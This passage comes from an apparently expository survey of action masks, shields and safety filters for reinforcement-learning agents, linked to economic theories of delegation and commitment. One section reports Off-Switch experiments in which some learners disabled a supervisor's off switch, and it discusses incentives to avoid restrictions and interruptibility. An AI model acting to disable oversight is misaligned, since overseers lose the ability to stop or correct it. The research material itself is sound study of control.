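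More frequent updates lowered the reward here, probably because a shield based on little data confined the agent before it had found the better checkpoints. In a task with several goals and many holes, more frequent updates raised the reward, which was 84.8 with updates every 500 runs and 54.4 with updates every 1,500. Brorholt and colleagues found no interval that worked best everywhere.

The shield's lookahead also had a large effect on reward and safety. In the gravity task, looking ahead 6 steps gave a reward of 24.6 with 47.1% of runs unsafe, while looking ahead 200 steps gave 1.2 with 1.5% unsafe. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the risky road and got a reward of 9.57, with 40.1% of runs unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and got a reward of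 5.12, with no unsafe runs.

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on a random 5% of moves so that the shield would not block its own data. When they confined these random moves to permitted actions, the agent generally stopped exploring once the shield had permitted one route. In the gravity task and one other, this kept the agent from finding better routes. Letting the agent ignore the shield, however, leaves about one move in twenty unprotected during training.

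A cautious shield did not always produce a safer policy. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the agent first found an imperfect route. It had the most data about that route, so its worst-case estimates made the route look safer than the alternatives. A shield based on those estimates then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one may have existed. Shields based on best-case estimates let the agent try other routes until it learned that they were dangerous.

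## How much to leave open when the policy knows more than the planner

Several of the shields in the gravity and drone tasks lost return because the planner lacked information. Sometimes the policy has that information, as when a robot's camera shows something missing from the planner's map. Leaving more actions open lets the robot act on what it sees, but each extra option also gives it another chance to make a mistake.

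### A break-even error rate

Suppose the delivery robot can take its normal route, which gives a reward of 6, or a route through a gate, which gives 40 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The gate is open 10% of the time. The robot can see whether it is open, but the planner has only the 10% probability. In the planner's model, the gate route has an average reward of 0.1 × 40 = 4, so a planner that compared averages would mask it. But a robot that took the gate route whenever the gate was open, and the normal route otherwise, would average 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4.

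Now suppose the robot picks the wrong route with probability e, whether the gate is open or closed. Its expected return is

0.1 × [40(1 − e) + 6e] + 0.9 × 6(1 − e) = 9.4 − 8.8e.

Masking the gate route guarantees a return of 6, so when the gate is open 10% of the time, the mask improves the expected return only if e is above 3.4/8.8, or about 0.39. If the gate is open only 1% of the time, the expected return without the mask is 6.34 − 6.28e, and the threshold falls to about 0.05. For a robot that is right nine times in ten (e = 0.1), the planner should therefore leave the gate route available in the first case and mask it in the second.

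The robot's two possible mistakes have different costs. If it misses an open gate, it earns 6, the same as under the mask. Only driving to a closed gate makes it worse off than the mask would. If the robot misses an open gate with probability m and drives to a closed one with probability f, leaving the route available changes its return by

3.4(1 − m) − 5.4f.

A robot that misses nine out of ten open gates but never drives to a closed one still gains 0.34. To decide whether to keep the gate route, the planner only needs to know from the robot's records how often the gate is open when the robot goes there. The route is worth keeping if that rate is above 6/40, or 15%. This is the masking condition again, with the action's value averaged over the times the policy chooses it.

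The planner may also have partial information. Suppose the gate is open only when a guard is on duty, which is 30% of the time, and the planner knows the guard's hours. It can then mask the gate route only when the guard is away. The expected return becomes 9.4 − 4.6e:

| Error rate e | No mask | Mask when the guard is away | Mask always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.40 | 9.40 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 7.64 | 8.48 | 6 |
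| 0.4 | 5.88 | 7.56 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4.12 | 6.64 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2.36 | 5.72 | 6 |

The partial mask does not worsen a perfect robot's performance, because it removes the gate route only when the gate is certainly closed. It also outperforms a permanent mask at any error rate below about 0.74.

### Capping a biased expert

Economists study a similar problem, called delegation, in a line of work that Bengt Holmström began in 1977. A principal, such as a company's owner, needs a decision from an agent, such as a manager, who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal chooses a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks from it. The principal cannot pay the agent more for better decisions, just as a planner that can only mask a finished policy cannot reward it for better actions.

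Suppose a program orders stock for a shop. The ideal order is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The program can determine the ideal order, but its target is always 30 units higher. If the owner lets it order any amount, every order is 30 too high and the average squared error is 900. If the owner always orders 50, the average squared error is 833. The best rule is a cap of 70, which lowers the error to 540. The cap takes effect whenever the ideal order is above 40, and the average ideal order in those cases is also 70.

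| Program's bias | No limit | Best cap | Error with best cap | Error with a fixed order of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 87 | 833 |
| 30 | 900 | 70 | 540 | 833 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 833 | 833 |

The owner should permit nearly everything when the bias is small, but at a bias of 50 the cap always binds and the program's knowledge is useless to the owner.

Early work on delegation considered only permitted sets without gaps, such as "anything up to 70". Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, allowed any set and derived conditions under which a set without gaps is still best. These conditions hold when the principal's and agent's preferences are similar enough.

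The theory applies best to a policy that errs consistently in one direction, like the robot trained with too low a discount factor. The robot at the gate makes random mistakes instead, and the best restriction depends on where those mistakes are harmful.

### Minimum savings

The agent and the principal can also be the same person at different times. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider someone who will divide a fixed sum between spending now, c, and spending later, k. A taste shock θ, which only this person observes, determines how valuable present spending is. It might be high if the boiler has just broken down. Before learning θ, the person wants their later choice to maximise

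θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W measure the benefit of spending in each period. When the time comes, they instead maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where β is at most 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend now.

The person can remove any part of the budget in advance. If they knew θ, they would remove everything except the best division, as Gul and Pesendorfer's diner does by choosing a restaurant that serves only salad. If β were 1, they would face no temptation and would keep every option. The problem is nontrivial only when the person faces temptation and does not yet know θ.

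Suppose the person has 100 to divide, U and W are both logarithms, and θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The ideal plan is to spend about 33 now if θ is low and 60 if it is high. With a β of 0.6 and a free choice, the person would instead spend about 45 or 71. If the only options are 33 and 60, they choose correctly in both cases. When θ is low they would like to spend a little more than 33, but 60 is too much.

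This stops working when β is below about 0.57, because the person would choose 60 even when θ is low. Amador and colleagues prove that when temptation is somewhat stronger than this, the best menu still has two options, but they are no longer the ideal ones. When β is at or below the ratio of the low θ to the high one, which is a third here, a single option is best, and in this example the person would commit to spending 50.

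Their main result is that when shocks can take any value in a range, the best menu always includes a minimum level of savings that binds for some values of θ. This is because the tempted person behaves as the earlier planner would if the shock were θ/β. Suppose β is 0.8 and θ is never above 1.5. A tempted person with a θ of 1.3 spends as much as the planner would at 1.625, which is above the maximum, so no possible shock could justify that spending. The planner therefore loses nothing by treating all such cases alike.

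The minimum should in fact bind in more cases than these. It starts to bind at the value θₚ that satisfies

θₚ/β = average of θ over all values above θₚ.

The planner thus sets the limit at what would be right for the average case in which it binds, just as the shop owner does with the cap of 70. If θ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and U and W are logarithms, the best minimums are:

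| β | Minimum savings out of 100 | How often the minimum binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 100% |

In this example, the minimum is the only restriction the person needs. Amador and colleagues prove that a minimum is enough if and only if larger shocks do not become rare too quickly. Specifically, below θₚ, a 1% increase in θ must not lower its probability density by more than (2 − β)/(1 − β) percent, which is 6% when β is 0.8.

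If the density falls faster than this, the planner can do better by also removing a range of options from the middle. People who would have chosen something in that range must move to one of its edges, which helps if they move to lower spending and hurts if they move to higher spending. When the density falls steeply, most of them are near the lower edge, so removing the range helps on balance. The best menu may even include options that waste some of the money, because the waste discourages people from choosing them without good reason. A mask can't do this, since it can't attach a penalty to an action it allows.

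The result also requires an upper limit on θ. Amador and colleagues give a counterexample in which shocks follow a Pareto distribution, so very large ones are rare but always possible. The best menu then offers either complete freedom or no choice, depending on how often large shocks occur. With a β of 0.8, a person should keep every option if their shock is more than twice its minimum value 6% of the time, but commit to a single plan if this happens only 1.6% of the time. A planner with little data on emergencies could easily confuse the two cases.

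The same mathematics applies when the planner and the chooser are different parties. A parent may value schooling more than a child does, while only the child knows how tiring school is that year. The corresponding rule is a minimum amount of schooling. Citizens may want less public spending than their government does, while the government knows more about what is needed. The rule is then a cap on spending. For a learned policy, β would measure how much less the policy weights later rewards than the planner does.

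All this assumes that each period's shock is independent of the last. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, study governments whose spending needs tend to persist. In their model, the best rule set in advance depends on past spending, and a government that spends heavily today faces looser limits tomorrow. Loose limits do more damage when the government's needs are low, and needs are more likely to be low tomorrow if they are low today. The prospect of looser limits therefore deters heavy spending more strongly in governments that don't need the money than in those that do. A reactive policy would respond to such a rule only if it had trained under it and its state included enough of the past.

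### Misjudging one's own errors

These theories assume that whoever sets the restriction knows how strong the bias is. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested a savings account in the Philippines whose customers had to judge this for themselves. The study included 913 people, mostly low-income women. The account required fixed deposits, usually weekly, towards a goal such as school fees. Customers who fell three deposits behind lost the account and paid a penalty to charity. They chose the penalty, with a minimum of 150 pesos (roughly a day's wage) or 250 pesos, depending on the goal.

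The bank offered the account to 423 people, and 114 of them (27%) opened one. By the date of their savings goals, people offered the account, including those who declined it, had saved an average of 429 pesos more than a control group. But 63 of the 114 who opened one (55%) defaulted, and 35 of these made no deposit after the first. The penalty took the entire balance of 31 customers.

John's explanation is that many customers chose penalties that were too small to change their behaviour. In the model, a person must give up some spending now to buy something worthwhile later. Suppose they earn 100 in each of two periods and want something that costs 160 and is worth 200 to them. They must save 60 in the first period. There is a 10% chance that they lose the second period's income, in which case they simply spend the 60. On average, saving therefore brings a later benefit of 0.1 × 60 + 0.9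 × 100 = 96. A person who weights later benefits by β will save only if the penalty for not saving is at least

60 − 96β.

If a person's β is 0.4, the penalty must be at least 21.6. If they believe their β is 0.5, they will choose a penalty of 12, because a larger one would only increase their loss if they became unable to save. But 12 is too little, so they spend the money, pay the penalty and end up worse off than with no contract. In this model, even slight overconfidence leads to default, because the person leaves no margin for error.

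The data fit this explanation fairly well. About 80% of customers chose the lowest possible penalty. Bad luck seems unlikely to explain most of the defaults, because 31% of customers stopped right after the first deposit, while only about 3% of people a week reported emergencies. People whose survey answers suggested a bias towards the present, but who reported little temptation, were especially likely to open an account and then default. Customers with less say over their household's budget also defaulted more often, so family disagreements probably played a part.

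John does not treat every default as harm, since some customers saved money before they defaulted. Defaulters paid a total of 11,370 pesos in penalties, which would have been offset if each of the 51 successful customers had gained at least 223 pesos from reaching their goal. But 71% of the defaulters chose not to sign up for a second round, compared with 35% of those who had succeeded.

The bank offered another group an account that only blocked withdrawals until a chosen date or amount. More people opened this one (42%), but it raised average savings by only 148 pesos. 79% of its customers never made a second deposit, because blocking withdrawals doesn't make people pay money in.

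A mask prevents the policy from choosing an action at all, while a small penalty may not be enough to deter it. But a planner that misjudges a policy's errors can still mask too few actions. For example, masking only one of the greedy policy's two overrated actions lowered its return.

### Choosing a restriction by its results

A planner that is unsure how often a policy errs can try different restrictions and compare the returns, but this may take many runs. If the gate is open 10% of the time and the robot errs 20% of the time, leaving the gate route available gains 1.64 per run on average, but individual returns vary so much that it takes about 140 runs for the gain to reach twice its standard error. If the gate is open 1% of the time and the robot errs 2% of the time, it takes about 1,000 runs.

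Mu, Theocharous and colleagues automate the comparison for policies that are still learning in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*. A human expert supplies several candidate restrictions, which may be wrong, and can include no restriction as an option. The program trains a separate learner under each. Before every run, it takes each learner's average past return, adds a bonus that is larger for learners it has tried less often, and picks the learner with the highest total. Every learner can use the data from that run where its own restriction allows.

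The program drops a learner if three conditions hold:

- Its value estimates have barely changed over its last 20 runs.
- Another learner has a higher average return.
- A learner with a looser version of the same restriction remains.

The last condition means that dropping a learner never permanently rules out a policy, because the looser restriction permits everything the stricter one did.

Mu and colleagues tested the program on three simulators built for practical problems and on a game about landing a spacecraft. These figures show how many times as many runs two other methods needed to reach 90% of the best return:

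| Task | Learner with no restriction | Same idea without dropping learners |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing algebra problems for students | At least 20 | 3.0 |
| Recommending films | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Choosing HIV treatments | 5.5 | 27 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The algebra task had 13 candidate restrictions, each a map of which skills students should master first. The strictest one led to fast learning but a much lower final return, so an expert who imposed it alone would have done lasting damage. In the HIV task, every restriction eventually did worse than no restriction. The program still learned faster than the unrestricted learner, and dropping the bad restrictions mattered most in this task.

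The method evaluates a restriction only by its returns, and it has to apply the restriction to measure them. That is acceptable in a simulator or for film recommendations, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to keep a robot away from a stairwell.

### Narrowing a person's choices

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) adjust the size of the permitted set instead of choosing from a list of restrictions. Their study reverses the usual roles, with a learned agent deciding which actions to permit and a person choosing among them.

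The agent scores every action, and the program rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The permitted set contains the best action and every other action a for which

score(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε.

The parameter ε sets how much choice the person has. With an ε of 1 they can take any action, and with an ε of 0 they can usually take only the action the agent scores highest. W is a small random boost drawn at each step. Suppose the scores are 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0, and ε is 0.1. The person can choose between the top two actions, and also the third if W is at least 0.02, which happens about 5% of the time in the experiment's settings. The number of options therefore depends on how close the other scores are to the best one, and the person may have only one option if the best action is clearly ahead.

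The random boost makes the average reward change smoothly with ε, so results for one value also say something about nearby values. The program that tunes ε relies on this. It works as follows:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
2. Have people play several games with ε set to the midpoint of each interval, and average their rewards.
3. Discard any interval whose average is below the best by more than (2 + L/2) times the interval's length, where L is a limit on how steeply the average reward can change with ε.
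4. Split the remaining intervals in half and repeat with more games for each, until the budget runs out.

In the experiment, the program uses 4 games per interval in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third. Straitouri and colleagues prove that the reward from the chosen ε approaches the best possible reward as the budget grows. Their proof puts an extremely loose limit, L, on the curve's steepness: about 1.6 million times the largest single-step reward for a discount factor of 0.99. In practice they set L to 150, which works only if the true curve is much less steep than the proof guarantees.

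In a test of the system, 1,600 people each played ten games about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the other burning tiles may spread fire to their neighbours. Tiles with more trees catch fire more easily, and a burning tile goes out by itself after three steps. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire. The agent had trained on 150,000 games, with an action mask that limited it to burning tiles next to healthy ones.

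People did best with an ε of about 0.08 to 0.12, when their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people with a free choice and 2.31% higher than that of the agent playing alone. Both differences were statistically significant. Most of the improvement over free choice came from the agent's skill, since the agent alone was far better than unaided players. The 2.31% gain over the agent shows that people still added something when they chose among the actions the agent rated highest. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same games to find the best range and to measure its advantage.

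The tuning program found the best range on the recorded games. For the same number of games, it came closer to the best reward than a method that divided its trials evenly among 100 values.

If the tuning is accurate, the system should never do worse on average than the person or the agent alone, because the tuning can choose an ε of 1 or 0. Straitouri and colleagues point out that they tested only one simple game and used the same ε in every state. Varying ε by state might do better, just as masking the gate route only when the guard is away works better than masking it all the time.

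The experiment also didn't test a chooser with private information. The method allows for it, and the paper gives the example of a doctor who has talked to the patient. But the agent in the fire game saw the same board as the players, so the players' contribution must have come from judging some close decisions better than the agent did.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to learned policies. A person with a shorter list can think harder about what remains, while a masked policy only rescales its probabilities. However, a little evidence comes from simulated players that the researchers built before the main study. These followed simple rules, scored about as well as 30 volunteers, and also did best when ε was no higher than 0.3.

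## How a learner responds when its actions are overridden

A policy that is still learning may adapt to a restriction. Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm and on whether the program, after an override, records the action the policy proposed or the one the machine executed.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process with a rule, P_A(a | π, s), that gives the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Without overrides, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s), and with a mask it equals π(a | s) rescaled over the allowed actions. The rule can also describe a human who interrupts the machine, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy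 before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) restates the model to make clear that the policy's input includes the state but not the override.

Suppose a worn wheel makes the delivery robot miss nine turns out of ten. From the hall, the robot can leave its parcel at reception for a reward of 3 or enter a corridor. In the corridor, it can turn into the right office for 10, leave the parcel at a desk for 5 or drive on to the far end for 1. If it misses the turn, it drives on, so trying to turn is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 on average. The best plan is to enter the corridor and leave the parcel at the desk.

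Langlois and Everitt compare four kinds of learner. Three of them keep a table of action values and, after each step, move the value of the executed action towards a target. Ignoring discounting in the rewards, the four learners would treat the worn wheel as follows:

| Learner | Target | Overrides it allows for | Robot's plan | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) | None | Corridor, try to turn | 1.9 |
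| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the policy | None | Corridor, try to turn | 1.9 |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ × Q(s′, a′), with a′ the next executed action | Later ones | Reception | 3 |
| Direct reward maximisation | None; compares the returns of whole policies | All | Corridor, desk | 5 |

An executed turn always reaches the office, so turning has a value of 10 in all three tables. Q-learning therefore values the corridor at 10 as well, and so does Virtual Sarsa once its policy always picks the highest-valued action. Langlois and Everitt proved that both converge to the action values of the task without overrides. Empirical Sarsa values the corridor at 1.9, the robot's average return there, so the robot prefers reception. But it would still try to turn if it were placed in the corridor. Evolution strategies, an example of direct reward maximisation, vary the policy's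 parameters and keep the changes that raise the total return, which includes the effect of every override.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had obtained part of this result in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They studied interruptions that temporarily hand control to a fixed alternative policy, and showed that these affect what ordinary Sarsa learns but not what Q-learning learns. They also modified Sarsa so that interruptions do not affect what it learns. Other researchers later suggested that the difference was whether an algorithm learns from its own policy's behaviour, as Sarsa does, or can learn from any behaviour, as Q-learning can. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it evaluates its own policy but overrides still do not affect what it learns.

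The convergence proofs for Q-learning require the learner to keep executing every action in every state. A permanent mask breaks this condition. If Q-learning stores executed actions, it never updates the masked action's value, and the maximum in its target may keep using that action's initial value. Krasowski and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to take the maximum over permitted actions only, so that Q-learning accounts for the mask.

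### Naive and sophisticated choosers

In decision theory, a naive chooser expects to follow its plan but later departs from it, while a sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them, as in Strotz's consistent planning. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa resemble the naive chooser because they value the corridor as if the robot would make the turn. Empirical Sarsa resembles the sophisticated chooser because it values the corridor by what usually happens there.

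However, a naive person abandons the plan because their preferences change, while the robot departs from it because of the wheel, with its action values unchanged. Experience may teach a naive person to expect their own lapses, but more of it doesn't help Q-learning. The robot's data already include every missed turn, recorded as "drive on", but these don't lower the target because it uses the maximum value over the next actions, whichever action the robot then takes.

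A sophisticated person controls the present choice and only has to predict later ones. Empirical Sarsa assumes the learner controls its present action too, which is wrong for a robot with a worn wheel. Direct reward maximisation also avoids this error, and it corresponds to neither type of chooser.

A sophisticated chooser with a finite number of decisions can find a plan by working backwards from the last decision, but empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. In Langlois and Everitt's counterexample, the override replaces an action only if the policy chooses it with probability 1. That action has the highest value until the policy always chooses it. The override then takes effect, and another action has a higher value.

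### The whisky and the off switch

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners on two small grid worlds. In Whisky-Gold, an agent heading to a goal can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but afterwards random moves often replace its own. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent has first disabled the switch. A designer would presumably want the agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone.

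None of the four learners both left the supervisor's override switch alone and avoided the whisky, which also overrode their actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignored overrides from either source, so they left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy took both kinds of override into account, so they avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. In general, some learners acquire an incentive to avoid a restriction that lowers their reward.

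These are the policies after 100 million training steps. Virtual Sarsa's policy was less stable than the others. In Off-Switch, individual runs alternated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. They also made the whisky more harmful than in the original version, by biasing the random moves away from the goal, to make the task easier to learn.

A learner that ignores overrides can earn less reward. In a third test, the reward had a flaw, and a supervisor who detected that the policy would exploit it ended the run with a reward of −3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept proposing the exploit, although doing the task properly would have earned 2. Langlois and Everitt argue that these learners may still be preferable, because the supervisor can learn from their blocked proposals that the reward is wrong.

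A designer can get the wanted behaviour in both grid worlds by recording the action the agent proposed when it is drunk, and the action it executed when the supervisor interrupts. The random drunken moves then become part of the environment, and Q-learning learns that drinking whisky lowers its total reward. Recording proposed actions would also help the robot with the worn wheel, because trying to turn would have a value of 1.9 and Q-learning would choose the desk. This works only when the override depends on nothing beyond the state and the policy's choice there.

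### Which action to store

Designers of safety filters face the same choice at every correction. Take again the car whose filter reduces a steering proposal of 8° to the safe limit of 5°. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record the step:

- the proposed 8°, with the reward that 5° earned;
- the proposed 8°, with that reward minus a penalty for the intervention;
- the executed 5°, with its reward;
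- both the penalised proposal and the executed action, as two records.

Storing the executed action gives an accurate record of what happened, but algorithms that learn only from their current policy's choices need the action that the policy proposed. Storing the executed action also leaves the learner with no data on unsafe actions, so their estimated values may be far too high, as in learning from a fixed dataset.

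Storing the proposal causes a different problem. Proposals of 6°, 7° and 8° all become 5° and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. If the best angle is 4°, a policy that proposes 8° gets no signal to move towards it, because the value estimates are flat above 5°. The policy may therefore keep proposing angles that the filter blocks. In Markgraf and colleagues' illustration with a simulated quadrotor, the policy's proposals were still outside the safe set after 50 updates, and correcting them would not have produced the best safe action.

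A penalty proportional to the squared correction makes the reward fall as proposals move further past the limit. With a limit of 5° and a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 for a proposal of 8° and 0.1 for one of 6°, so training pushes the policy back towards the limit. In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, storing proposed actions with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions, on average across five algorithms. This held both for filters that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones and for filters that chose the nearest safe action. Storing executed actions, either alone or in addition to the proposed ones, helped only with the nearest-action filter and lowered performance with random replacement.

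But the penalty changes the objective, so it can also hurt performance. Markgraf and colleagues tested it on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task. With A2C, which learns a stochastic policy, the penalty improved results considerably on the pendulum and quadrotor tasks and slightly on the energy task. It slightly lowered the return in the navigation task, where the shortest safe route passes close to obstacles and good actions therefore lie near the safety limit. In the pendulum task, large penalty weights sometimes made performance much worse.

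Designers can instead build the filter into the policy, so that training accounts for how each correction depends on the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best attainable return is the same whether the filter is in the policy or the environment. For A2C, even the updates are identical. The built-in filter worked worse for TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in the same state. When a small change in an unsafe proposal leaves the executed action unchanged, the training signal in that direction is exactly zero, and several runs failed to converge. With the filter in the environment, the learner has to estimate this flat region, where changing the proposal has no effect, from data, and small errors in the estimate can leave enough slope for learning to continue. With extra penalties, the built-in version matched or beat the penalised alternative, but took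 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

### Oscillation at the boundary

A machine can shake when its policy repeatedly steers it towards a limit and the filter steers it away. Engineers call this chattering. Oh and colleagues note that earlier work on control systems reported chattering for policies designed without regard to the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured chattering in their simulated drone by how quickly the motor commands changed during a flight with the filter on. The average rate was 16.4 for policies trained without the filter or a penalty on its corrections. It fell to 7.5 for policies trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1, and to 3.8 with a weight of 10.

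Much of this improvement came from penalties, not from the filter. Policies trained with a penalty for breaking the limits but without the filter averaged between 3.2 and 10.0, depending on the size of the penalty. The smoothest of them had a slightly lower return than the unpenalised policies. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also reduced chattering in all the policies by having the filter consider the policy's next two proposals instead of one.

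### When somebody removes the filter

A policy trained inside a filter may never learn to stay safe on its own, because the filter hides the consequences of its unsafe proposals. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this by flying the same drone policies with and without the filter. These are the average returns, out of a maximum of 250:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
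|---|---|---|
| In the filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| In the filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| In the filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| In the filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |

The policy with the highest return under the filter was nearly useless without it. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowered the return under the filter by only 3.4 points and removed most of the dependence on it, although results without the filter still varied by about 50 points. Policies with equal returns can still differ in safety. Every group of policies broke the limits when flown without the filter, though larger penalties led to fewer violations.

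Designers have a practical reason to remove the filter when they control a team of robots. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), a central filter needs the position and proposed action of every robot. For 20 robots it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time between commands, while a trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. But robots trained with the filter using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, collided in 98% of runs once the filter was removed.

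The remedy has two parts. First, the policy learns only from executed actions, using a method that never takes a maximum over untried ones. The data from these actions lack near-collisions, because the filter has kept the robots out of them. Second, the program generates near-collision states, computes what the filter would do in each, and trains the policy to imitate it, so no robot has to enter a dangerous state.

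Gadipudi and colleagues also proved a limit on how far imperfect imitation can take a robot past its safety margin. The filter lets a robot approach the margin at a speed of at most α times the remaining distance. If the policy sets the robot's velocity directly and never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than ν, a robot that starts outside the margin never crosses it by more than ν/α. For example, if α is 2 per second and the excess is at most 0.1 metres per second, the robot crosses the margin by at most 5 centimetres, so a margin wider than that prevents collisions.

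In 1,800 simulated test runs without a filter, policies that observed only each robot's surroundings had no collisions. An earlier method, which shapes the reward instead, had collisions in up to 44% of runs. When each robot observed the whole scene, the new method had collisions in up to 8.3% of runs. Policies trained with three robots also controlled teams of 20, but stayed free of collisions only in teams of up to eight.

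Keeping the filter is simpler when there is enough computing time, but the policy still has to train with it. Wu and colleagues found that late filtering left their robots proposing unsafe moves. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without the filter's corrections for a simulated car that earns reward by driving in a circle. The policy trained with corrections had an average return of 19.2 and completed 100% of its runs safely, compared with 9.0 and 98.4% for the policy trained without them.

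When Zhang and colleagues froze a trained filter and trained a new policy through it, the new policy scored 18.5 with no violations. An operator can therefore replace the policy and keep the filter, as long as the new policy trains with it.

### Who can lift the restriction

Odysseus stayed tied to the mast because he could not untie the ropes and his sailors refused to. A learned policy is similarly bound if none of its actions can affect the mask or filter. In Off-Switch, one action could affect the restriction, so it lasted only with algorithms that had no incentive to take that action.

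The operator is usually free to remove the restriction, and may want to if it slows the machine down or lowers its return. The restriction therefore commits the operator only if somebody else has to agree to its removal, or if removing it would leave the operator worse off. A learner's dependence on the restriction has the second effect, even though nobody intended it. With a penalty weight of 1, removing the drone's filter would cut its return by 85%, and so would a software crash or broken sensor that disabled the filter.

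With a penalty weight of 10, the drone's average return would be as high without the filter as with it, so an operator who looked only at return would have no reason to keep the filter. But the drone would break its limits more often without it, and the operator would notice this only by counting violations separately.

A policy that has learned to imitate the filter has no separate component that someone could switch off. It can keep following the restriction after the filter is removed, but only in states similar enough to those it trained on, and further training for reward alone could undo the restriction.
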